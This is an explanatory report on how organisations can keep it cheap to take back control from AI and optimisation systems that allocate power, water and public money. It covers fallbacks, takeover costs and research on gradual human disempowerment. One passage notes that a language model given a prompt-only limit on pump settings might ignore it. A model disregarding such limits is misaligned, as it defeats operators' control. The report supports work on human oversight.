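# Keeping it cheap to take back control from AI systems that allocate resources

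## What is handed over to allocation systems, and what taking it back means

An allocation system is software that decides or recommends who or what gets a limited resource, such as electricity, drinking water, track space or public money. Some use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. Others use mathematical optimisation, which searches for the cheapest plan that meets stated conditions, or apply fixed rules. Organisations adopt them because they work faster than people and often save money. Over time, though, staff may forget how to do the job and managers may retire the older method, which makes it slow and expensive to take the decisions back.

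A water utility deciding which pumps to run overnight has to fill its reservoirs enough by morning, and electricity costs more at some hours than at others. San Jose Water, in California, used to rank its pumps by field tests of their efficiency. Water Online's *Smarter Pumps, Lower Emissions* reports that the results could be two to five years old, while electricity prices rose by as much as 30% at peak hours. Control-room staff also tend to schedule pumps conservatively, and the optimiser in *Real-Time Multiobjective Optimization of Operation of Water Supply Systems* includes a measure of reliability partly to mimic this.

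Software can do the calculations and leave the decision to staff. *Strides in energy efficiency*, a water utility's newsletter, describes a program from the supplier Suez that uses tank levels, demand patterns and energy prices. Every 30 minutes it gives control staff a complete schedule for pumps and valves, which they use to decide when to fill about 80 reservoirs. According to Suez's *The Challenges in El Paso, Texas*, that city uses the same product. At K-water, South Korea's state water company, the software turns pumps on and off itself.

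### Power dispatch in Great Britain

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps the frequency of Great Britain's grid at 50 hertz by telling power stations, batteries and other units to raise or lower their output. Its control room has used a program called the Bulk Dispatch Optimiser to instruct small units since December 2023 and batteries since January 2024. Loukarakis and Dolan (2024) describe the program in *Balancing Programme Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group* as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation in which some quantities vary freely and others, such as whether a unit is on or off, take only whole numbers. It uses no machine learning.

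An older program first calculates how much power each group of units, or "zone", should supply. Engineers review the state of the grid, allow for risk and set a band of acceptable power for the zone. The optimiser then chooses an output P(u,t) for each unit u in each minute t so as to

minimise Σ cost(u,t), subject to L(t) ≤ Σ P(u,t) ≤ U(t),

where L and U are the bottom and top of the engineers' band. Further conditions cover how fast a unit can change its output, how long it must stay on or off, and how much energy a battery can deliver. A run takes about 60 seconds. A further program turns the answer into instructions, and engineers look these over before sending them.

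Engineers may refuse the result and, as the trade magazine Utility Week reported in March 2024, "pick out some of the units and re-run the programme" instead of sending the batch. How useful this is depends on what an engineer can notice in the time available. In its first weeks of use, the optimiser miscalculated some costs at the boundary between two price periods, and the same error affected the components that should have warned engineers about high prices. NESO fixed the fault in January 2024, and Loukarakis and Dolan report that it rarely had an effect. They also concede that it is not always obvious, even with the full data, why a more expensive unit was chosen over a cheaper one. An engineer glancing at a batch can catch a large error but has little chance of redoing the calculation.

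Commercial pressure also discourages refusal. Battery owners have complained that the control room passes over their cheap power in favour of gas plants, and NESO publishes a "skip rate" that measures how often such skips occur. According to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026), the rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Skips differ from overrides, in which a person replaces a single output with a different decision. NESO's *Answers to your questions* attributes skips to several causes, including technical limits, rejected instructions, the division of units into zones and the management of operational risk. But an engineer who passes over the cheapest unit for a sound reason can also raise the skip rate, and a manager who watched only that rate would see the engineer's judgement as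 waste.

NESO has since extended the method. Its *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) lists the National Dispatch Optimiser as live, giving advice for the whole system every five minutes. As of March 2026, the tool it will replace was still running alongside it. Keeping an old method running alongside a new one and comparing the results is called parallel running.

### Water treatment in South Korea

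K-water's system uses machine learning and acts on its own results. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes models that are trained on one to three years of plant data and run every one to five minutes. They set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes, from raw water intake to disinfection. Shin reports 43 plants in the programme.

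An operator used to set the chemical dose by hand, after testing the water in the plant's laboratory and comparing the result with a reference table. This took more than 30 minutes when the water changed suddenly. The software now reads temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity from sensors, sorts the raw water into one of ten types, predicts the dose with a regression model and applies it.

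Tokyo's waterworks bureau, which toured the Hwaseong plant in October 2024, also noted that people had minimal involvement in the dosing rates (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, *A1-HRD 17th Meeting*, 2025). The plant still had 25 employees, working shifts in teams of four. Neither Shin nor K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* states whether someone on shift may refuse a dose. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the body that certified the project, praises the system because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". That is a reason to ask more questions about whether people could take back control of the plant, because skill at dosing by hand would matter most when a storm muddies the river, and staff who never do it in a storm get no practice.

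### Trains and public budgets

In transport, the handover has gone less far. Railways share out track and platforms among trains, including freight. For now, people in control centres redo the plan all day as delays occur, often within minutes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Swiss and German railways, describes two designs that operators are exploring. In one, the software detects a problem, decides and acts, while supervisors adjust settings such as the priority of certain trains or the delay that triggers a new plan. In the other, the software and the dispatcher propose and check solutions together, so the dispatcher can turn down a particular plan.

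Public budget tools decide less often, once per assessment, and the result may stand for a year or more. An assessor asks a person a fixed set of questions about, for example, washing, walking and memory. The tool converts the answers into points, adds them up and places the person in a class, and each class has a set sum of money or number of hours of help. In the simplest version, the score is s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the answer to question i and wᵢ is its weight, and everyone whose score falls between two cut-offs gets the same budget. Two people whose scores differ by one point can therefore get different budgets, and a need that no question covers adds nothing to the score. Law and policy determine whether the assessor may then correct the budget, which is the point in dispute over Australia's aged care tool.

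### Four degrees of authority

These systems differ in technique, but for someone who may have to take over it matters more what happens when nobody does anything.

| Degree of authority | If nobody acts | What staff can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing changes | Accept, alter or ignore it | The 30-minute pump schedule |
| Action unless vetoed | The output takes effect | Stop or replace it in time | A pump optimiser that sends settings straight to the equipment while staff watch |
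| Action within operating limits | Outputs inside the limits take effect; others wait for approval | Set the limits and decide the exceptions | A dosing program that may move the dose only within a set range |
| Binding output with no override | The output takes effect | Carry it out | A budget tool whose result the assessor cannot change |

Operating limits are bounds on what a system may decide without a person's approval. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) contains an unusually exact one. In its design for the drainage system of Chaohu, in China, a language model revises the pump settings proposed by another AI model. It may switch on extra pumps, but it may not switch off any pump that the proposal has on. This guards against flooding but not against needless pumping. The rule is only an instruction in the language model's prompt, so the model might not follow it. A separate check that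 rejects forbidden settings would enforce the limit.

Limits on a plan are easy to confuse with limits on authority. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a planned tool that will let British engineers set limits for a congested part of the grid and have the optimiser work within them. Those limits shape what the optimiser proposes. They become operating limits in the sense used here only if its proposals are sent out without anyone's approval.

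The degree of control handed over can also change without much notice. In Loukarakis and Dolan's account, engineers review the Bulk Dispatch Optimiser's output before instructions are sent, which makes the system advisory. In September 2024, however, NESO told the industry that its platform creates bulk instructions and sends them "automatically to the selected units". The two accounts may describe the same procedure, with an approval step somewhere in it. But if approval has become a button that staff always press, the system is close to acting unless vetoed, even if its manual describes it differently.

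### How far direct control has gone by late 2026

The clearest cases of AI in direct control are in water treatment. After a visit to Hwaseong, the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025) reported that AI runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use there. The Korean firm SK Ecoplant's earlier AI suggested settings to operators, but in August 2024 the company announced that the software would apply them without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced Korea's first such project for a local waterworks.

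Electricity grid operators are more cautious. Mussi and colleagues found that grid engineers mostly look for solutions by hand and test them in simulations, and have few tools that recommend an action. NESO uses machine learning to set how much reserve capacity it holds, but its programme for AI-powered dispatch is still in development. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* presents a 2025 roadmap in which the first components shadow the control room in the second half of 2026 and the complete system does so later. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding the development of AI tools to support grid operators in real time.

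American utilities already use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found in October that uneven results and poor audit trails were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace what information an AI system used, what it did and why. Regulators have also begun to seek answers, and New York has issued a reporting order for its utilities.

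Researchers are testing agents built on language models, which could take on a wider range of tasks. *WaterAdmin* (2026) tested such agents on a simulated network with two water sources, three tanks and 92 demand points, but even there it left the pumps attached to the tanks under fixed rules.

### Shutdown, override and takeover

People can intervene in an allocation system in several ways, which plans often fail to distinguish. A shutdown stops the software. An override changes one of its outputs and leaves it running. In a takeover, people resume making decisions that the software had been making. Using an override is the smallest takeover, since it covers one decision. A full takeover covers all of them for as long as it lasts.

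An off switch only shuts the system down, and someone still has to do its work. Suppose the dosing program at a water treatment plant is switched off during a storm. The dosing pump may hold its last setting or stop altogether, and either becomes wrong as the river gets muddier. Even though the switch worked, the town may get badly treated water until someone works out a new dose. With the laboratory method that K-water's operators used before, the first correction would take more than half an hour, and the software would have run at least six times by then.

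A service fails during a takeover if the takeover time is longer than the available time. Takeover time runs from the decision to take over until people, or whatever replaces the software, run the service acceptably. Available time is how long the service stays within safe or lawful limits once the software stops. Full reservoirs give a water-pumping service more available time. A power grid has much less, because supply must match demand continuously. Engineers call such a system tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part reaches the others quickly, with little stock or delay between them.

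The fallback is the arrangement that replaces the software, such as trained staff, simple rules, an older system or another supplier's product. It has to cope with both the volume and the difficulty of the work. British control engineers can still telephone instructions to power stations when the electronic links fail; NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) lists less need for such calls as a benefit of its new links. But NESO first applied the optimiser to batteries and small units because there are so many of them, and a few engineers with telephones could not instruct them all minute by minute. Extra staff also take time to train. When NESO recruited engineers in autumn 2024 to help dispatch batteries, it expected their full training to last until early spring.

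The takeover cost is everything lost or spent because people take back control from an allocation system, including worse service while the takeover lasts. For battery dispatch, it would include the more expensive power that engineers bought because they could not compare every offer. Skill decay, the loss of trained abilities that people don't use, raises the takeover cost the longer the software runs undisturbed. Officials can switch off a public budget tool in a moment, but new applicants get no decision until officials have the legal power, staff and case files to set budgets themselves, so the takeover cost falls largely on applicants.

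## Estimating the cost of taking back control before handing it over

The best time to estimate the cost of taking back control is before the allocation system goes live, while the staff who do the work by hand still have their jobs, the older method still runs, and the supplier still wants the contract. Five years later all of that may have changed, and the organisation will learn the cost only when it has to take back control.

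### Listing decisions and choosing a degree of authority

The estimate starts with a list of the decisions that the software will make. "Pump control" is too broad an entry because it includes both the overnight schedule, which staff can redo at leisure, and the response to a burst main, when they have only minutes to act. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires each team to keep a register of what it has delegated, how much authority it gave, why, and what resulted. The framework forbids delegating anything without an entry. Allocation systems need such a register because software that only gave advice can start acting automatically without anyone deciding that it should.

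The organisation next estimates the cost of taking back control for each entry, using the formula below. It can then choose one of the four degrees of authority, from advice to binding output.

Before comparing costs, the organisation should check whether staff could take over in time. If they would need six hours to resume chemical dosing and the water stays safe for two, the software should only advise until the organisation has closed that gap. Where there is enough time, the software's yearly saving should exceed the yearly cost of staying ready to take over plus the yearly probability of a takeover multiplied by its cost. It also matters whether anyone can undo a wrong output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists reversibility, cost and the difficulty of checking the result among the features of a task to weigh before delegating it. An hour of needless pumping wastes electricity,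 but an overdose of chlorine reaches people's taps, so dosing needs an operating limit even if the software is usually right.

Buyers should ask for these intermediate controls early. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and AI agents, found few controls between full operation and shutdown. The design company Figma disabled its Make Design feature when it caused trouble, and Bing limited the length of its chatbot's sessions. Both measures reduced the product for every user. A waterworks does not have Figma's option, because it cannot stop dosing the water while a problem is fixed. The paper also notes that an action can be undone only if designers have preserved what reversing it requires.

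The organisation should repeat the estimate every year, because delegation changes the figures that went into it. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, notes that managers can hand a task back to a person at once, but this does not restore the person's skill. Heydari also describes how tracking only the software's lead over unaided staff can mislead. If performance with the software falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, the lead grows from 10 points to 15, which looks like success even though both have fallen. A yearly review should therefore record both scores.

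It should also be able to reduce the software's authority. *HAIF* warns that organisations under pressure to be productive "ratchet delegation upward", and recommends making reductions routine and free of stigma. Heydari points out that noisy measurements and the expense of switching can make it better to leave a stable arrangement alone, so a small change in an estimate shouldn't always lead to a change in the arrangement.

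### The formula, and the terms that grow

The takeover cost R is the sum of five terms:

R = S + D + hT + W + X

- S is the cost of finding and training staff.
- D is the cost of rebuilding missing records.
- hT is the loss per hour of inadequate service, h, multiplied by the takeover time in hours, T.
- W is the cost of worse performance on the fallback.
- X is the cost of leaving the supplier's contract.

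R includes losses to the public as well as the operator's bills. A household that boils its water for a week bears part of the takeover cost even if the utility never compensates it. The third and fourth terms cover different periods. Takeover time ends when the service becomes acceptable, and W covers the costs after that, such as higher electricity bills during the months when staff schedule the pumps by hand.

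Multiplying h by T assumes that every hour does the same damage, which is often wrong. A town with full reservoirs, for example, loses almost nothing in the first hours but a great deal once they run low. For a service with such a buffer, the estimate is more accurate if it counts only the hours by which takeover time exceeds available time.

Most of the terms grow the longer a system runs undisturbed. S rises as experienced staff retire and the others forget. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) is among the mathematical models that describe this process. D rises with every decision for which nobody recorded the reasons. W rises as the old method falls out of date. For example, a pump schedule from before a new housing estate was built will not suit the network that now serves it. X can rise or fall, since a contract close to expiry is cheap to leave unless the organisation has built other software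 around the product.

The product hT needs the most attention because h and T can grow together. T increases as skills and records decay, and h increases as managers put more of the service under the software's control. If an hour of bad service costs $5,000 and a takeover lasts 12 hours, the loss is $60,000, but if both double, the loss rises to $240,000.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A mid-sized water company has delegated pumping and dosing to an allocation system. The company can pay for upkeep (regular practice for staff, complete records, a maintained fallback and better exit terms) or go without it. The table shows what it would cost to take back full control after the system has run for several years.

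| Part of the takeover cost | Without upkeep | With upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and training | $1,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Rebuilding records | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Inadequate service, at $10,000 an hour | $1,200,000 (120 hours) | $120,000 (12 hours) |
| Worse performance on the fallback | $800,000 | $280,000 |
| Contract exit | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Total (R) | $4,000,000 | $800,000 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an event that forces the company to take back control, such as a cyberattack or the supplier's bankruptcy. Upkeep lowers the cost of that event by $3.2 million, so it is worth up to 0.10 × $3,200,000 = $320,000 a year. If upkeep costs $200,000 a year, the company comes out $120,000 a year ahead on average. In nine years out of ten, though, it will spend the $200,000 and save nothing.

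The 10% is the least certain number here. Few organisations have seen enough forced takeovers to estimate their frequency, and a single figure can look more precise than it is. It helps to calculate how likely a takeover must be for upkeep to be worth its cost. At $200,000 a year, the break-even probability is 200,000 ÷ 3,200,000, or 6.25%. A board that cannot agree whether the risk is 8% or 15% can still agree to pay for upkeep, since both estimates are above that threshold. If members' estimates run from 1% to 20%, they should look for cheaper upkeep or better evidence before deciding. The $320,000 is also too high for the first year or two, when staff still remember the work and the company without upkeep would not yet face the full $4 million.

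The takeover cost also affects whether the company will put up with a system that works badly without failing outright. Suppose a flaw in the software does $50,000 of harm a month, perhaps by wearing out pumps or leaving one district with low pressure. If the company plans to replace the software in five years anyway, the flaw will do $3 million of harm by then. Putting up with the flaw is cheaper than a $4 million takeover, but a takeover that ends the harm for $800,000 saves $2.2 million.

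Over those five years, the company without upkeep would tolerate any flaw that did less than about $67,000 of harm a month, while the company with upkeep would tolerate only those that did less than about $13,000. Even careful, well-informed managers would do this. Heydari reaches the same result more generally, finding that a change is worth making only if its immediate and future benefits together exceed the cost of switching, so keeping the current arrangement is sometimes the rational choice. A high takeover cost makes it rational in more cases. The ability to correct such flaws is a benefit on top of the $320,000, as long as the 10% covers only events that force a takeover.

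### Option value

Economists call the value of being able to change course later "option value". The term has two meanings, and each gives a different reason to pay for upkeep.

The older one comes from Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell the argument through Weisbrod's example of a privately owned park with unique trees. The owner can charge visitors but cannot charge people who might want to visit one day. If the fees fall short of costs, the owner closes the park, even though the fees plus what potential visitors would have paid to keep it open might have covered the costs. Weisbrod thought the problem significant for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very expensive to restart after a closure. His other examples included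 hospitals and city transport.

The economist Long objected in 1967 that the difficulty of restarting supply was irrelevant, and that what mattered was the lack of a good substitute. Reiling and Anderson agree with Weisbrod that restarting must be difficult, since otherwise a supplier could resume when customers appeared, but they accept Long's point about substitutes and add that the good must be impossible to store. Skilled standby staff at a waterworks fit these conditions well. The company needs them rarely and at unpredictable times, may have no substitute for them, cannot store a skill that fades without use, and would take months to train replacements.

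The second meaning concerns learning. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and, separately, the economist Claude Henry studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of land when nobody can undo the development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result with two periods. Let B₀ and B₁ be the second-period benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it. Both are uncertain in the first period and known by the start of the second. Then

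option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The first part is the expected result of someone who waits, learns and then picks the better course. The second is the expected result of someone who picks now, on averages alone. The difference can never be negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

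Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility can close its manual control room for good today or keep it for a year to see how the software performs in storms. The software has a 90% chance of proving sound, which would make relying on it worth $1 million more than manual control over the following years. It has a 10% chance of proving unsound, which would make relying on it worth $5 million less. A utility that closes the room now must rely on the software in either case, so its expected gain over manual control is 0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million = $400,000. A utility that keeps the room can return to manual control if the software proves unsound, so its expected gain is 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. The $500,000 difference is the option value of keeping the room, which makes sense if the extra year costs less than that.

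This works only if the utility learns something during the trial year. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, and Fisher shows that learning and flexibility are worthless without each other. If no storm comes that year, the utility will have paid for the control room and learned little. It would do better to test the software on records of past storms while the room is still staffed.

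People do seem to behave as the theory recommends in the laboratory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects to learn more will make a less irreversible choice today. The experiment did not test whether people still do so when they have to justify the budget for standby staff every year.

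Anyone using these figures should check for overlap before adding option value to the $320,000, because both may include the benefit of escaping bad software. Long made a similar objection to Weisbrod's concept of option value, arguing that it replaced an existing measure of consumers' benefit and should not be added to it.

### Keeping the authority but losing the ability

So far the takeover cost has been something that managers can raise or lower. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose that choice without AI suddenly seizing power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. States, for example, need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did the work, people would lose influence as workers, and their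 votes and purchases would carry less weight as a result. Elections would continue, but politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

Two parts of the argument apply directly to allocation systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up. They also expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and employers stop investing in a skill because they think AI will soon replace it. If that is right, S in the formula can start to rise before a system is installed, because young engineers choose other careers.

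Kulveit and colleagues support this mostly with argument. Their best historical evidence is the comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to answer to them less. The comparison makes it plausible that people's influence is linked to how much they are needed, but it does not show that AI will break that link or that the damage would be permanent. They propose ways to measure the trend, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but do not report such measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of this kind, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A single water company can get into trouble without such progress, because it can come to depend on a product that never improves.

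In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the same danger at a scale that an operator can use. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They say the ability to intervene depends on six things: whether people can locate the process, observe what it does, order it to stop, and isolate it; how much else relies on it; and whether an independent fallback exists. Our invented company without upkeep could do well on the first four and still leave the software running, because too much else relies on it and there is no independent fallback.

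Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis, but unlike the engineering method of that name, it does not score each possible failure for likelihood and ease of detection. They describe their list as uncalibrated. They also say that delegation, even on a large scale, is not permanent disempowerment while people retain real ways of reversing it. They count fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions among the things that lower the cost of interruption.

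A single organisation can easily test the claim that people may keep the authority to take back control after losing the ability to do so, by ordering a takeover and timing it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) suggests a reasonable standard, "governable dependence", which accepts reliance on AI as long as people can observe it and keep the abilities their role still requires. The framework doesn't specify those abilities, so somebody has to decide which they are. The register of delegated decisions is a good place to record the answer.

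### The proposed reversibility threshold

If taking back control keeps getting more expensive, eventually nobody may be willing to pay for it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this point the "reversibility threshold". Institutions can still rebuild their expertise by normal means before they reach it, but afterwards rebuilding would take so much money for so long, in competition with AI systems that already do the work well, that no rational institution would attempt it.

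Sahoo models the ability of people to contest and change an AI system's allocations as

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t)),

where C is that ability in year t, D is the share of decisions delegated, and u is 1 if the ability goes unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main values, δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its remaining ability each year and has about 16% left after ten years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these values, and at anywhere from 8 to 50 years with others.

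Sahoo takes the threshold's appearance in all these runs as a sign that it is real. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so ability can never rise. An institution that keeps delegating will eventually fall below any threshold, whatever values are used, and the runs can test only how fast this happens.

The values come from other fields, including outsourcing and the psychology of memory, and some of the support looks doubtful. Sahoo supports the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month by citing a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The only historical test uses the US federal budget, where inflation-adjusted spending on prevention, by Sahoo's classification, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. No AI system made those allocations, and a smaller budget doesn't necessarily mean a lost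 ability. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 52% of total federal spending in 2024, which is impossible for $92 billion in a budget of several trillion. Sahoo acknowledges that one country is too few and that the parameters are very uncertain. Given these problems, the dates are too poorly supported to use in planning.

The idea is still useful on a smaller scale. In the worked example, the company without upkeep has crossed a threshold for one flaw, because a takeover costs $4 million and the flaw will do only $3 million of harm before the software is due for replacement. The company would not have crossed the threshold for a flaw that did $100,000 of harm a month. A manager can recalculate this every year without a theory of civilisation, and can bring the company back across the threshold by paying for training and records.

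### Is standby capacity waste?

The main objection to maintaining the ability to take back control is that an organization has to pay people to be ready for work they hardly ever do. A competitor that drops this upkeep can charge less.

Hospitals have had this argument for decades, because they keep beds empty to avoid turning patients away. Gaynor and Anderson (1993), in *Uncertain Demand, The Structure of Hospital Costs*, used data from more than 5,000 American hospitals for 1983 to 1987 and estimated that an empty bed cost $61,395 in 1987 dollars. They also estimated that a hospital that cut its beds by 1% would cut its costs by slightly over 0.5%. They call the cost of empty beds substantial but smaller than some others had indicated. By 1992 about 35% of beds were empty, and some politicians wanted to pay less to hospitals with low occupancy. But the estimate leaves out what empty beds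 are worth in an epidemic, so it can't show whether they are waste. Similarly, a utility's accounts include the training budget every year but never the disasters that were avoided.

The objection is sometimes right. If the yearly chance of a takeover in the worked example were 1%, upkeep would be worth $32,000, and a company that spent $200,000 on it would waste most of the money. Upkeep also has little value where a good substitute is available at short notice, or where the software makes decisions that can wait a month.

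Competition is the harder part, because it may lead a company to drop upkeep that is well worth having. Suppose customers bear the table's costs for inadequate service and for worse performance on the fallback, while the company bears the rest. Upkeep then lowers the company's takeover cost from $2 million to $400,000. At a 10% yearly chance of a takeover, that saving is worth $160,000 a year to the company. Upkeep costs $200,000, so the company will drop it, even though it is worth $320,000 to the company and its customers together.

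Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, found a flaw in Weisbrod's analysis of the park. If owners could charge each customer exactly what the service was worth to them, as Weisbrod assumed, an option to buy it later would have no value. Krashinsky still kept the concept because markets for such goods fail in two ways. Owners cannot set prices that precisely, and people who benefit from standby capacity can leave others to pay for it.

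The usual remedies are to pay for the capacity or to require it of everyone. Grid operators already hold reserve power routinely. A rule that applies to every water company in a country removes most of the advantage of dropping upkeep, since customers can't buy their tap water from abroad. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is more worrying for firms that compete across borders, where a national rule would put domestic firms at a disadvantage. Even there the outcome is uncertain, since Sienicki and Sienicki note that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliability can all work against a race to cut safety. If a water company had to compensate customers for every hour of bad service, upkeep would be worth far more to it than $160,000.

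Neighbouring utilities could also share a trained team and split the cost. If five companies each face an independent 10% risk, they will rarely need the team in the same week. But if all five run the same supplier's software, one faulty update could stop them all on the same morning, leaving four without a team.

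## Building something to fall back on and a smooth way to switch

A fallback has to keep working when the allocation system has failed, and switching to it must not itself cause damage. A water company's operators may know the network well enough to run it without the system, but still burst a pipe if the pumps change speed suddenly during the switch.

### Five kinds of fallback

The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of fallback, though a particular plant may differ.

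| Fallback | What it costs to keep | How well it performs | Failures it shares with the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Wages, practice and enough staff on every shift | Good with odd events, slow with many small decisions | Wrong sensor readings, blank control screens |
| Simple fixed rules | Little, apart from updates when equipment changes | Steady but wasteful | Wrong sensor readings, broken pumps and valves |
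| Earlier version of the software | Storage, licences and testing | Close to the current version until conditions change | Most of them, including old bugs and the supplier's collapse |
| Analogue equipment | Purchase, maintenance and people on site | Crude, and limited to a few functions | Mechanical faults, but few software faults or cyberattacks |
| Second AI system | Up to as much as the first | Possibly as good as the first | Sensors, training data and computing supplier, unless the buyer chose different ones |

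The best measurements concern fixed rules. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compares fixed rules from the building-controls company Trane with an AI system that learns from experience which actions bring the best results. The team, from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane, tested both on chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university, and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

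By those figures, going back to the rules would raise energy use by about 10% at the first site (1 ÷ 0.91) and 15% at the second (1 ÷ 0.87). This increase is W in the takeover cost, the term for worse performance on the fallback. The rules kept within temperature and other limits about as often as the AI did. The gap in energy use was smallest when people most needed cooling, in hot weather and under heavy demand, because the machines were then running near full capacity and there was little left to optimise. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, though, and neglected rules would probably do worse.

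An earlier version of the software can be a risky fallback because the equipment may have changed since that version was saved. In the same trials, a sensor inside a chiller could read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. If technicians then corrected the chiller's sensor and the AI failed a week later, a version saved before the repair might still set the chiller to 47°F and get water at that temperature, which is over the limit. Fixed rules that set the chiller to 45°F would have overcooled the water before the repair but worked properly after it.

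Shared failures matter more than the quality of the backup, as some invented figures show. Suppose the main software fails in 2% of weeks and the backup would fail 5% of the times that someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both are down in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 19 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the main software's failures come from a sensor fault that also disables the backup. Both are then down in

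0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.29% of weeks,

or about once in six and a half years. Even a perfect backup would only bring this down to 0.2% if it used the same sensors, while a separate set of sensors would restore the original 0.1%. A buyer considering a second AI system should therefore ask first which data and equipment the two would have in common.

When sensors may be wrong, people have an advantage over fixed rules if they can check conditions for themselves. K-water's old laboratory test for the chemical dose was slow, but it did not depend on the sensors that the software reads. Fixed rules can act within seconds, but they are as vulnerable to a bad reading as the AI is. It makes sense for a treatment plant to keep both, so that the rules can hold a cautious dose while someone tests the water.

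### The US study of low-technology backups

Analogue equipment, such as dials, relays and hand-operated switches, contains no software for an attacker to alter. American senators became interested in it after hackers cut power to more than 225,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on the bill of that name, notes that the attack could have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

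The bill dealt with cyberattacks on industrial control systems in general, not AI. An earlier version, printed in U.S. *Senate Report 115-246*, told the national laboratories to evaluate ways of protecting the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems". When the Senate passed the measure in June 2019, Utility Dive described it as a study of replacing automated systems with low-tech redundancies. The committee's version authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot, voluntary for utilities, and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. It gave no agency power to issue new rules.

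Security Today (2019) reported that some security experts welcomed a return to manual operation, while others thought it could be costly and inefficient. One critic, Ian Thornton-Trump of the insurer AmTrust, said utilities did not need to disconnect from the internet but should make sure nobody could control their systems from it.

Congress included the measure in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Department of Energy set up a task force to carry it out. According to Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF*, 35 organisations took part. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the results: a national strategy for considering cybersecurity from the start of engineering design, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for the electricity industry's control systems, and 20 categories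 of vulnerability. Two standards bodies have taken up parts of this work. But none of the results it lists is an analogue backup or a test of one, and the department lists its final report on the law as "coming soon".

A utility therefore cannot learn from this study what analogue backups cost or how well they perform. Meanwhile, public money has supported more digital equipment. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes state and federal programmes that help utilities install advanced meters and AI-powered analytics. Analogue equipment is probably justified only for a narrow set of uses. A float switch, for example, starts a pump mechanically when the water in a tank drops too low. It cannot schedule a network, but it will still work if the software, the data link and the electronic level sensor have all failed.

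### If people would do worse than the faulty software

A human fallback may perform worse than a faulty AI system. Someone who hasn't scheduled pumps for three years could easily waste more electricity than a slightly miscalibrated program, and switching the program off would then increase the waste.

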